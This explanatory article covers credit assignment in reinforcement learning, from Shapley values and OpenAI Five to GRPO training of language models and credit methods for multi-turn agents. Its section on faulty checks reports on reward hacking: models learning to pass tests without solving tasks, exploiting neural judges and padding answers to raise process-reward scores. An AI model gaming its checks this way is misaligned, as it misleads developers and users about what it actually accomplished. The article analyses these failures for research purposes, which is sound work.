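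Difference rewards also don't divide up the result. Suppose robot A could deliver 2 parcels alone, robot B could deliver 4, and together they deliver 10. A's difference reward is 10 − 4 = 6 and B's is 10 − 2 = 8, which add up to 14. *Shapley values*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, avoid this by adding the players one at a time and averaging over every order:

| Order | A adds | B adds | Total |
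|---|---|---|---|
| A joins first | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| B joins first | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The methods differ most when the players can replace each other. Suppose two robots reach a door worth 10 that either could open alone. Removing one changes nothing, so both difference rewards are 0. If both then learn to stay away, the door stays shut. Shapley values give each robot 5, but calculating them exactly requires the result for every possible subset of players. The number of subsets grows from 32 for five players to about a trillion for forty.

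QMIX, a well-known *value decomposition* method from 2018, learns a separate value for each agent and combines these values so that raising one never lowers the team's value. Each agent can then choose its own best action. This works badly when an agent's best action depends on what its teammate does. In *Towards Efficient Multi-Agent and Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, Chen (2025) tested a one-step game of this kind with three actions per player. QMIX failed to favour the best joint action, but a modified version succeeded.

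### Shapley values over time

Li and colleagues apply Shapley values to a single agent by treating each of its actions as a player. Their method replaces a random subset of an episode's actions with new choices from the policy and simulates the result. The simulation reuses the real episode's chance events until the two episodes diverge, then draws new ones. An action's credit is a weighted average of the resulting changes in return. Each simulation provides information about every action, so the method doesn't have to go through all the subsets.

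The researchers compared the method with PPO, REINFORCE and eight earlier credit-assignment methods, including RUDDER, COCOA and hindsight credit. The first test was their task with a branch of skill and a branch of luck, now 100 steps long. Without added noise, several earlier methods did as well or better. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, their method beat all the others, and PPO and REINFORCE failed.

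In the second test, the agent must make up to 25 correct choices in a row. A wrong choice ends the episode with an immediate reward worth about half the final one. Every run began with one successful episode in memory, so the agents had to learn from a success but not find one. All the earlier methods had failed by 15 steps. The new method kept working on longer chains, but only when combined with a scheme that replays the most important parts of old episodes.

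In this test, the method needed 16 simulated episodes for each real one, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it lost its advantage when they counted the simulated steps too. It also needs a way to simulate these alternatives, which a factory or hospital may not have.

They also calculated credit in a 13-step grid task with a key and a door. Picking up the key earned no immediate reward but got about as much credit as opening the door five steps later. The credit for the other steps depended on the baseline used for comparison. When the baseline was random actions, nearly every step got a similar share, since each had to be right. When it was an agent that already walked toward the goal but ignored walls, the steps after the door got almost no credit.

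### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 combines long delays with teamwork. Two teams of five heroes fight for about 45 minutes, and each hero can act roughly 20,000 times. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a program, OpenAI Five, through self-play. OpenAI used PPO with generalized advantage estimation and no special method for long-term credit assignment.

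In 2018, OpenAI reported raising the discount factor γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 while training an earlier version of OpenAI Five. This increased the time it takes a future reward to lose half its value from 46 seconds to about five minutes. Even so, at the start of the game, a win 45 minutes later counts for only about 0.2% of its full value.

Shaped rewards dealt with the remaining delay by giving the program feedback during the game. It earned points for gold, experience and destroyed towers, for example, and lost points when a hero died. The designers chose these rewards using their knowledge of the game, so people had already done part of the credit assignment. In a smaller one-against-one experiment, OpenAI based an agent's reward only on whether it won or lost. The agent still learned to play well, but about ten times more slowly.

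To divide credit among the heroes, OpenAI used a weight τ that it called *team spirit*:

reward of hero *i* = (1 − τ) · own reward + τ · team average

Suppose one hero earns 10 points and its four teammates earn nothing. With τ = 0, it keeps all 10. With τ = 0.5, it gets 6 and the others get 1 each, and with τ = 1, everyone gets 2. A low τ gives each hero a clearer signal about its own actions, but can make the hero selfish. OpenAI started low and raised τ towards 1, so the heroes learned basic skills before they learned to make sacrifices for the team. The formula only controls how widely the team shares each reward, and doesn't measure how much each hero contributed.

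The amount of experience made up for this crude division of credit. Over ten months of training, OpenAI Five played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2, or roughly 500 million games of 45 minutes. It processed batches of about 2 million time steps every two seconds. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. All these games used a restricted version of Dota 2 with 17 of its more than 100 heroes.

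OpenAI Five shows that standard methods can handle delays of thousands of steps, given useful intermediate rewards and a fast simulator. But it trained on 45,000 years of simulated practice, so it isn't evidence that these methods use experience efficiently. Few real tasks allow that much practice, and OpenAI didn't test whether a method such as RUDDER would have needed less.

### Why the standard methods remain standard

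In their 2023 survey, Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish the length of the delay from two other problems: few actions may affect the result, and many sequences of actions may lead to it. A method that solves one of these problems may not help with the others. Value transport, for example, skips the apples but doesn't identify which of the many steps around the key were necessary.

The special methods also replace one learning problem with another. RUDDER needs an accurate prediction of the return, hindsight credit needs accurate action probabilities, and counterfactual methods need a model or a summary that separates luck from skill. Each is hardest to learn at the start of training, when successes are rare and better credit assignment would help most. A standard value function has the same weakness, but it is simple, takes little computation and is already part of most systems. If rewards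 come often, as in many Atari games, a better method has little room to improve results.

Simple methods have also worked well for teams. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO, giving them all the same reward and using a value function that took in information about the whole team. This approach often matched or beat specialised methods in StarCraft battles, simulated football and Hanabi.

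It is also hard to tell which special method is best. Besides the disagreement over how to measure credit, Pignatelli and colleagues found no standard set of tests. Researchers usually report how well the agent ends up playing, which also depends on exploration, network design and tuning. The problem persists in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), which discusses COCOA and the method of Mesnard and colleagues as close relatives of its own approach but doesn't benchmark against them. Li and colleagues ran a broad comparison, but on tasks they had designed to show their method's strengths. The older methods failed on a chain of 15 steps, which may partly reflect how those methods were set up.

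The evidence therefore suggests that these methods are most likely to help when the delay is long, the rewards in between are noisy, experience is hard to gather, and nobody knows enough about the task to design useful intermediate rewards. When people do have that knowledge, a program can sometimes use it. For example, Chen had a language model judge an agent's actions after its attempts, and it was about as accurate with 10 attempts as Monte Carlo estimates were with 1,000.

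## Why does reinforcement learning work on maths and code?

Reinforcement learning works on maths and code because a program can check the answers with little computation, and because the language model being trained already gets some of them right. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or mainly makes it more reliable at what it could already do. The checks are also sometimes wrong, and training can reinforce errors they miss.

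A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and a complete answer is an episode. A *verifiable reward* is an outcome reward computed by an automatic check. In maths, the check compares the final answer with a known one, and in coding, it runs the model's program against a set of tests.

### Comparing answers to the same question

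*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a widely used training method called *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, picking each token at random according to its own probabilities.
2. The check gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The method compares each reward with the average for the group.
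4. It makes every token of a better-than-average answer more likely, and every token of a worse-than-average answer less likely.

The size of the change depends on the advantage:

advantage of answer *i* = (reward of answer *i* − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four answers get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Every token gets the advantage of its whole answer, so a false start that the model later corrected gets +1 if the answer is correct, and good steps before a mistake get −1 if the answer is wrong.

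This is REINFORCE with the group's average as the baseline. PPO instead uses a value network, which has to predict from a half-written answer whether the final result will be correct. For language models, this network is usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO does without it, which saves memory and computing. However, GRPO often needs far more answers per question, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. It keeps PPO's limit on the size of each update, known as *clipping*.

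Several variants leave out the division by the standard deviation. If one of 16 answers is correct, its advantage is 0.94 before the division and 3.9 after it. If half the answers are correct, the division only raises the advantage of each correct one from 0.5 to 1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats this as a bias, because it gives extra weight to questions that are too easy or too hard. The paper's own variant, Dr. GRPO, drops this division. It also drops the division by answer length, which makes the penalty per token smaller for long wrong answers than for short ones. This smaller penalty may partly explain why answers grow longer during training.

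In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), dividing by the standard deviation generally worsened final results on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

If all the answers in a group are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Another variant, DAPO, discards such groups and samples replacements. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the three methods as different ways of handling the standard deviation of a group's rewards.

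### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known early result. DeepSeek started with a *base model*, which had only learned to predict the next token in 14.8 trillion tokens of text, mostly from web pages and e-books. It then applied GRPO without first training the model on worked solutions. During this training, the model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format.

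Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 answers to each question. Over 10,400 steps, this came to about 5.3 million answers, slightly more than the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's first run.

The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. The answers became much longer, and the model more often checked its work or tried a different approach, without being shown how. Its answers also mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read. For the more polished DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added readable examples and several more stages of training. This model scored 79.8% on the AIME, so the extra stages mostly improved other abilities, such as following instructions.

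These results are now mainly of historical interest. DeepSeek-R1 couldn't use tools such as calculators or search engines, and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluation took too long. Developers have since extended the method to both. In the systems Zhang surveyed in 2026, a model may search the web, run code and correct its own programs over 10 to 100 turns or more before it receives a reward.

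### How this compares with learning a game

Maths and code meet several of the conditions that make board games easy to learn from. A program can check an answer quickly without a human judge, and a correct answer is close to what the designer wants. The model can also attempt the same question again, or return to the middle of an answer and continue differently.

Unlike self-play, training on maths and code has no opponent that improves along with the model. As the model gets better at a fixed set of questions, it answers more of them correctly on every attempt and learns nothing from those, so developers have to keep finding harder questions.

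DeepSeek's training also lacked a search for better tokens like AlphaGo Zero's search for better moves. DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search but gave up on it for training. A text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, and when DeepSeek limited the number of branches, the search could get stuck on poor solutions. Training a value network accurate enough to guide the search was also hard.

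The model therefore had to learn from the result alone. DeepSeek-R1's answers to AIME problems average about 23,000 tokens, according to Zhang, and GRPO assigns the same credit to every token of an answer. The resulting noise is probably smaller than one would expect from this length, because many tokens are nearly automatic choices, such as the end of a word or the next symbol in a copied equation.

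### Why the starting model matters

AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because one side wins every game of Go, however badly both sides play. A program that chose tokens at random would write gibberish and practically never solve a maths problem. Without an occasional success, there is nothing to reinforce:

| Chance that one answer is correct | Chance of at least one correct answer in 16 |
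|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0016% |

Learning from human text first makes a model succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to be useful. DeepSeek noted that its base model had been trained on a lot of maths and code, so it could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some web pages in the training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned indirectly from stronger systems.

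DeepSeek's first experiments, with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, consistently failed to improve AIME scores meaningfully. As their answers became longer, the models began repeating themselves. The same approach worked with models of 32 billion parameters or more. DeepSeek later also got good results from a 7-billion-parameter model that already specialised in mathematics, so size wasn't the only factor.

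*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested the effect of the starting point more directly by applying reinforcement learning to versions of a model saved at different stages of its earlier training. The earliest versions barely improved, even with correct rewards, while later versions improved more.

### Does the training add new ability?

Researchers often measure what a model can do at all with *pass@k*, the share of problems it solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 45%, but its pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

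Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. (In coding and image problems, the starting models had already had some further training.) These are the results for one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems:

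| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | New problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ways of reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained version solved 19, all among those 23. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, although this test covered only two problems.

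By contrast, a model trained on answers written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every number of attempts. *DeepSeekMath* had already reported that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of majority votes but not pass@k.

A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. In one set of school-level questions, the base model produced at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass every test.

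The decline in pass@256 may have come partly from training too long on too few problems. If each step used one batch of 128 problems, 450 steps went through the training set about 29 times, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through its questions 1.6 times. Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms. On new problems, three of the resulting models scored slightly above the base model's pass@256 of 69.1%, and three scored below it.

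### Evidence for new ability

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, including problems from a test set that the model hadn't trained on. Updating the model only on the hardest group of questions raised its pass@256 above the base model's, while updates on easier questions could lower it. An overall decline in pass@256 can therefore hide gains on the hardest problems.

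Other experiments suggest that the result depends on what the model learned earlier. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly trained base model improved both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning adds little breadth when a model has already studied correct solutions to the same questions. This can't fully explain Yue and colleagues' maths results, because they also started from base models. Also, 32 attempts are too few to rule out the base model overtaking the reinforcement-trained one when both are given more attempts.

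According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), longer training in a project called ProRL kept extending what the model could solve on some difficult coding tasks and some unfamiliar ones, but progress stopped on others.

Two recent results support the sceptical side. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed which answers a model produced, but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that one training run raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 below the base model's, and calls this "decisive". However, the test had only 30 problems, so a single problem changes pass@64 by 3.3 points.

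The two sides also mean different things by "new ability". A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so training can't produce an answer that was impossible before. A program that plays Go at random also has a tiny chance of playing a perfect game, but nobody would say that AlphaGo Zero merely became more reliable at something it could already do. In practice, raising the chance of a solution from one in a million to one in two is a new ability. A model that fails a problem 256 times may also still be able to solve it, since a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time.

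*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) similarly interprets a fall in pass@k as evidence that training has shifted probability between problems, rather than evidence that the base model sets an absolute limit.

The evidence suggests that training on verifiable rewards mostly improves a model's reliability on problems that it sometimes solves already. It can also help the model find some solutions that it would otherwise be very unlikely to produce, especially when the training concentrates on hard problems. Yue and colleagues' results count against the idea that a model trained this way will keep discovering new strategies as freely as AlphaGo Zero did. They suggest that relying on human text makes successes possible but also keeps most attempts close to what the model has already seen.

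### Gains from random rewards

Some models improved even when the reward did not favour correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, while rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) notes that the same family of models also gained from rewards for format alone, and even from rewards for wrong answers.

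This is surprising because random rewards should cancel out. A correct answer is as likely to get +1 as −1, so without clipping the average update would be zero. *Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations:

- **Clipping** might strengthen habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which may help it with these problems.
- **Memorised test questions** might be the cause. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reproduce the rest of 54.6% of them. The figure for Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, was 3.8%.
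- **Stronger models** might benefit more generally. Some studies found gains in models outside the Qwen family, and argued that the effect of clipping was too small to explain them.

The wording of the prompts may also have affected the results. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that the prompts in one experiment left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box. Qwen's maths models are sensitive to such details, so the score before training may have been unusually low.

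Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo 2, or made them worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the newer 2025 AIME. On a benchmark that the model couldn't have memorised, only correct rewards led to stable gains. These results are good evidence that the content of the reward matters. They also show that one Qwen model's improvement on an old benchmark is weak evidence for a training method. Memorised problems could have affected the pass@k debate too, by making base models look more capable than they are.

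### When the check is wrong

Checking only the final answer can reward faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues present a base model's solution to an AIME problem as an example of correct reasoning. Near the end, the model uses 1,924 for a sum that should be 2,024, and 805 for one that should be 905. The errors cancel when it subtracts one sum from the other, so the final answer of 73 is right. In training, both errors would have received the same positive credit as the rest of the solution. A formal proof checker, like the one DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from, avoids this problem by checking every step.

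Tests for code can reject good solutions or accept bad ones. In July 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, and estimated that about 30% of its public tasks were broken. In training, a task whose tests reject every solution only wastes compute, because all the advantages are zero. It is worse if the tests accept only a particular wrong solution, because the model learns to produce it.

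Random errors in checking answers do less harm than consistent ones. If a check randomly rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, a correct answer gets an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.05. Training still moves in the right direction, but with more noise. If the same kind of wrong answer passes every time, however, the model can learn to produce it.

Cheating is the clearest case. Suppose that one of four attempts solves a task, one passes the tests without solving it, and two fail. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so every token of the cheating attempt gets +1, just like every token of the honest one. If the model starts out solving the task 5% of the time and cheating 15% of the time, training makes both more common, but at first it reinforces cheating three times as often. Better credit assignment wouldn't help, because it would only identify more precisely which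 actions made the cheating succeed.

A model's measured ability can depend heavily on whether cheating counts as success. METR, a research organisation, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR didn't consider these figures robust, but the difference is very large. This was a test of a finished model, so it doesn't show what caused the cheating. But if developers used the same tasks for training and didn't detect the cheating, they would be rewarding it.

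Whether a model learns to exploit a faulty check also depends on how capable the model is, how long the training lasts, and how easily the model can earn rewards honestly. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model too weak to find an error can't exploit it, so a check that worked for one model may fail for a more capable one.

DeepSeek used fixed rules to reward reasoning because it had found that models learned to exploit neural networks trained to judge answers. It still needed these networks for tasks such as writing, where no fixed rule can measure quality. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training against them could lead the model to exploit their mistakes.

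## How is credit assigned within a language-model agent's long task?

Researchers assign credit within an agent's long task by estimating how much each turn changed the chance of success. They sample continuations, train a critic, compare similar moments in different attempts, or have a language model judge the attempt afterwards. Several of these methods have worked better than giving every turn equal credit in small tests, but it is still unclear whether they work better than using the same amount of compute to make more attempts.

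An *agent* here is a language model that works in turns. In each turn it writes a response, which may contain a command such as a web search, and then sees the result. Zhang cites a setup for fixing software bugs in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Suppose such an agent issues a wrong command at turn 3, works sensibly for the next 61 turns, and fails the final tests. GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same credit, so it penalises those 61 turns as heavily as the mistake.

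Zhang's survey gives rough lengths for common benchmarks:

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Household tasks in text (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 or more | 200,000–1,000,000 |

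The survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026. It is a single-author preprint and doesn't claim to be a systematic review, but it is a useful overview of a field in which most methods are new.

It also describes experiments with a training framework called RAGEN, in which agents fell into an "echo trap", repeating the same safe actions, such as calling one tool again and again with the same settings. When a repetitive attempt happens to succeed, equal credit reinforces the repetition along with the useful turns.

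### Sampling continuations

The most direct way to assign credit to a step is to have the model finish the task several times from just before the step and several times from just after it, then compare the success rates. If 7 of 10 continuations succeed from before the step and 2 of 10 from after it, the step's credit is 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5. With so few samples, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.19, so its sign is more reliable than its size.

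*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) used this method to train models on maths problems. It replaced PPO's value network with the average result of nine continuations from each reasoning step, and gave all the tokens in a step the same credit. The model didn't train on the continuations.

They tested two models on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and three other methods in every case, and its lead was larger on MATH. Every method trained on 64 answers per question, but that number leaves out VinePPO's continuations. Their cost shows up in the training time:

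| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Time per training step, PPO | 80 seconds | 312 seconds |
| Time per training step, VinePPO | 380 seconds | 583 seconds |
| Reduction in steps needed to match PPO's best accuracy | 9× | 2.8× |
| Reported reduction in total time | 3.0× | 1.51× |

The larger model's figures are consistent with each other. For the smaller model, one-ninth as many steps, each taking 4.75 times as long, would cut the total time by a factor of only about 1.9, not 3.0. The step times are averages for MATH, so the steps in the speed comparison may have been shorter, but the 3.0 figure is less certain.

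Kazemnejad and colleagues also examined why PPO did worse. They used 256 continuations from each step to closely approximate its true value. PPO's value network was well trained by the usual measure, explaining 70–90% of the variance in values. But for most of the training, it did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. A network can get a good overall score by predicting which problems are easy, even if it can't distinguish good steps from bad ones within a problem.

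Most steps had little or no effect on the chance of success. In one example, a single step supplied the key idea, and the model always finished correctly after it.

The solutions in these tests were at most 1,024 tokens long. Sampling would take far more compute for an agent. In a 64-turn task, continuations range from a whole attempt, when sampled from turn 1, to a single turn, when sampled from turn 64. Sampling nine from each turn would therefore take about as much compute as 290 complete attempts.

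### Process reward models

A *process reward model* is a network that scores each step of an answer. Once trained, it can provide process rewards without new continuations. People can label the training examples, but this is expensive. Zhang describes an automatic alternative called Math-Shepherd, which samples continuations from a step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. A later method, OmegaPRM, uses fewer samples by dividing the solution into parts to find the error.

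These automatic labels measure whether a model can still succeed after a step, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is correct. A strong model may recover from a mistake, and a weak one may fail even after a correct step.

A model can also learn to game the scores. Suppose a correct solution has four steps that score 0.9 each, for a total of 3.6. Another has a fatal error that scores 0.1 and nine harmless restatements of the problem that score 0.8 each, for a total of 7.3. If training rewards the total, the model learns to pad its answers.

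PURE, a method from 2025, values a solution by its worst remaining step instead of the total, so the honest solution gets 0.9 and the padded one 0.1. This removes the benefit of padding, but only if the process reward model detects the error. Another approach, used by VinePPO, is to reward the *change* in the estimated chance of success. A restatement then gets no reward because it doesn't change that estimate, and the intermediate estimates cancel when the changes are summed, as in potential-based shaping.

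An agent's steps are harder to score than the steps in a maths solution, because the value of a search depends on what it finds, while a line of algebra is right or wrong as soon as it is written. Labelling a step by sampling continuations from it would also mean running the tools again for each continuation. According to Zhang, AgentPRM avoids this by training its scoring network with temporal differences, and needs about one-eighth as many samples as a version labelled by continuations. SWEET-RL instead gives the critic the correct answer during training, while the agent gets only the information it would have in use.

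### Critics for whole turns

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) presented one of the first methods to treat turns and tokens separately. As Zhang explains it, a critic learns the value of each complete response by temporal differences, and can learn from stored attempts. The agent then learns which tokens to write within a response, using the critic's value as the reward. For the software agent, the critic would have to divide credit among 64 responses instead of 131,000 tokens. In multi-turn dialogue tasks, ArCHer learned an effective policy where ordinary PPO with a single final reward failed, but it requires training another network.

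*VETTA* (2026) estimates both kinds of value with one critic, which keeps only the early layers of the pretrained model to save computation. The method gives each turn an advantage, then adjusts it for each token, with adjustments that average zero within the response. For example, if a turn has an advantage of +0.4 and its three tokens have adjustments of −0.2, 0 and +0.2, the tokens get +0.2, +0.4 and +0.6, which still average +0.4.

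Another way to reduce computation is to update the model on only some of its actions. CARL, also from Zhang's survey, chooses the actions the model was most uncertain about. In its tests, it matched training on all actions with 72% fewer gradient updates. The agent still had to complete every attempt, so the total reduction in computation was smaller. Uncertainty is also an imperfect guide to importance, because CARL might never correct the wrong call at turn 3 if the agent made it with full confidence.

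### Comparing turns across attempts

GRPO makes several attempts at each task, and these can be compared at single turns. Suppose four of eight attempts at a shopping task reach the same page of search results. Two open product A and succeed, and two open product B and fail. GiGPO, a method from 2025, finds such shared states and gives positive credit to opening A and negative credit to opening B. It needs no critic or extra continuations. Zhang reports that it improved on GRPO in ALFWorld and WebShop.

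In a long task, two attempts rarely reach the same state, so there is often no other step from that state to compare with. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) therefore compares each step with all similar ones and gives closer matches more weight. The paper reports consistent improvements, mainly with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The risk is that two pages can look alike but differ in something important, such as the contents of the shopping basket.

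*TreeHCA* (2026) warns that ordinary attempts may contain few alternatives at the moments that matter most. It creates more alternatives by branching the attempt, and credits each turn according to how its continuations end. Because it uses hindsight to choose among branches, it must also correct for that selection. Branching brings back some of the computation needed for sampling, but directs it to chosen points.

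### Judging actions in hindsight

Hindsight credit asks how much likelier an action becomes once the outcome is known. The original method needed a separate network to estimate this. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the agent's own language model instead. Their method, HCAPO, works as follows:

1. The agent completes an attempt.
2. The method adds the successful outcome to the prompt and has the model calculate how probable each of its actions now looks.
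3. It divides each action's score by the average score in that attempt.
4. It multiplies the result by the attempt's return and adds this signal to the usual GRPO credit.

If three actions score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, their average is 0.5 and their ratios to that average are 1.8, 0.8 and 0.4. In successful attempts, the method ignores any negative hindsight signal so it doesn't discourage actions that did no harm.

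With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO raised the success rate from GRPO's 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld. A version that also spreads credit over neighbouring steps reached 96.9% on ALFWorld. *GraphHCA* (2026) points out that HCAPO needs an extra pass of the language model to score the actions. This takes much less computation than generating new attempts, and the agent doesn't have to use its tools again.

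These are large gains, but HCAPO's ratio differs from the one in the original theory. The original divides by the probability of the *same* action before the outcome was known, while HCAPO divides by the average score of *different* actions in the attempt. Suppose the action that scored 0.9 was a routine click that the model would have made 90% of the time anyway. Its true ratio is 1, because knowing the outcome doesn't change its probability, but HCAPO gives it 1.8. The method may therefore partly reward actions for being predictable.

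The hindsight signal also does little to identify the wrong call at turn 3. If a failed attempt has a return of 0, multiplying that return by any ratio still gives 0, so the mistake gets the same credit as the sensible turns that followed.

*Leave-one-out* methods give each turn a difference reward, which is the actual result minus the estimated result if a default action had replaced that turn. If an attempt succeeded, and a model estimates a 30% chance of success with the default action in place of turn 20, that turn gets a credit of 0.7. Zhang notes that usually nobody runs the altered attempt, so the credit depends on the model's estimate and the choice of default action.

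### A model that judges its own attempt

A language model can also read a finished attempt and explain what went wrong. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) turns such comments into numbers. For each moment in an attempt, one model reads what happened next and writes advice for that moment. The method adds the advice to the agent's prompt and measures how the probabilities of its actions change:

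estimated advantage of *a* = β · log [probability with advice / probability without advice] + a constant

The constant is the same for all actions in a state, and β sets the scale. If the advice raises the probability of going left from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers the probability of going right from 0.8 to 0.4, the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old is +1.10 for left and −0.69 for right.

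The researchers first tested the method on a row of squares with a key at one end and a door at the other, where they could calculate the true advantages. The method needed about a hundredth as many sampled attempts as Monte Carlo estimation to estimate these advantages with similar accuracy. In four tasks from BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, training on the method's estimates reached about the same final performance as conventional reinforcement learning, with far fewer samples.

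Using fewer samples doesn't necessarily reduce computation, because a model has to write advice for every state and, in small environments, the agent's model must also score every possible action. The method for estimating advantages requires a short list of possible actions, such as "turn right" or "move forward", which a software agent lacks because it can write almost any command.

The test also suited a language model, which had learned from its training text that keys open doors. The paper proves that the change in probabilities always matches the advantages for *some* reward. That reward may not be the one the designer set, so bad advice gives steps precise credit for serving the wrong goal. Zhang similarly warns that a model may rate its own steps too highly.

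### Why agents are hard to replay

Sampling and leave-one-out comparisons are most convincing when the agent can return to the same situation. In a maths problem, this mostly means giving the model the same text again. An agent's situation also includes the outside world:

- A web page may have changed since the agent last visited it, or show different versions to different visitors.
- A tool may time out or refuse further requests.
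- The same code may give different results because of timing.
- A person in the conversation may answer differently.

Restoring the agent's files also won't undo some actions, such as sending an email at turn 20. Developers can avoid this problem by training in a closed test environment and saving copies of it, but Zhang notes that resetting such an environment can take seconds to minutes. At 30 seconds per reset, the 576 continuations for a 64-turn attempt would need almost five hours of setup, although many could run in parallel.

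Zhang cites a 2026 study by Nathaniel Matteson showing that feeding a model the same text again doesn't always restore its earlier internal state, which adds noise to estimates of token credit. Researchers can measure this noise by repeating branches that should be identical. If the measured value of the same branch sometimes shifts up or down by 0.1, a credit of 0.05 may be only noise.

Missing information can matter more than noise. An agent may call the wrong service because it ignored the instructions, or because nothing it had seen showed which service was right. A failed search may have been a reasonable way to find out which one to use. Zhang finds that most methods don't separate bad decisions from missing information. It may not even be possible to tell from a transcript whether an action helped or harmed, as in the earlier example of the doctor and the unrecorded symptom.

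### Finer credit or more attempts?

Zhang checked what 42 of the core papers reported about their experiments:

| Reported in the paper | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with credit for whole attempts | 40 |
| A test of the credit method's own contribution | 39 |
| The same model, data and budget for both sides | 19 |
| Extra computing, as a direct figure | 21 |
| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
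| No information about uncertainty | 21 |

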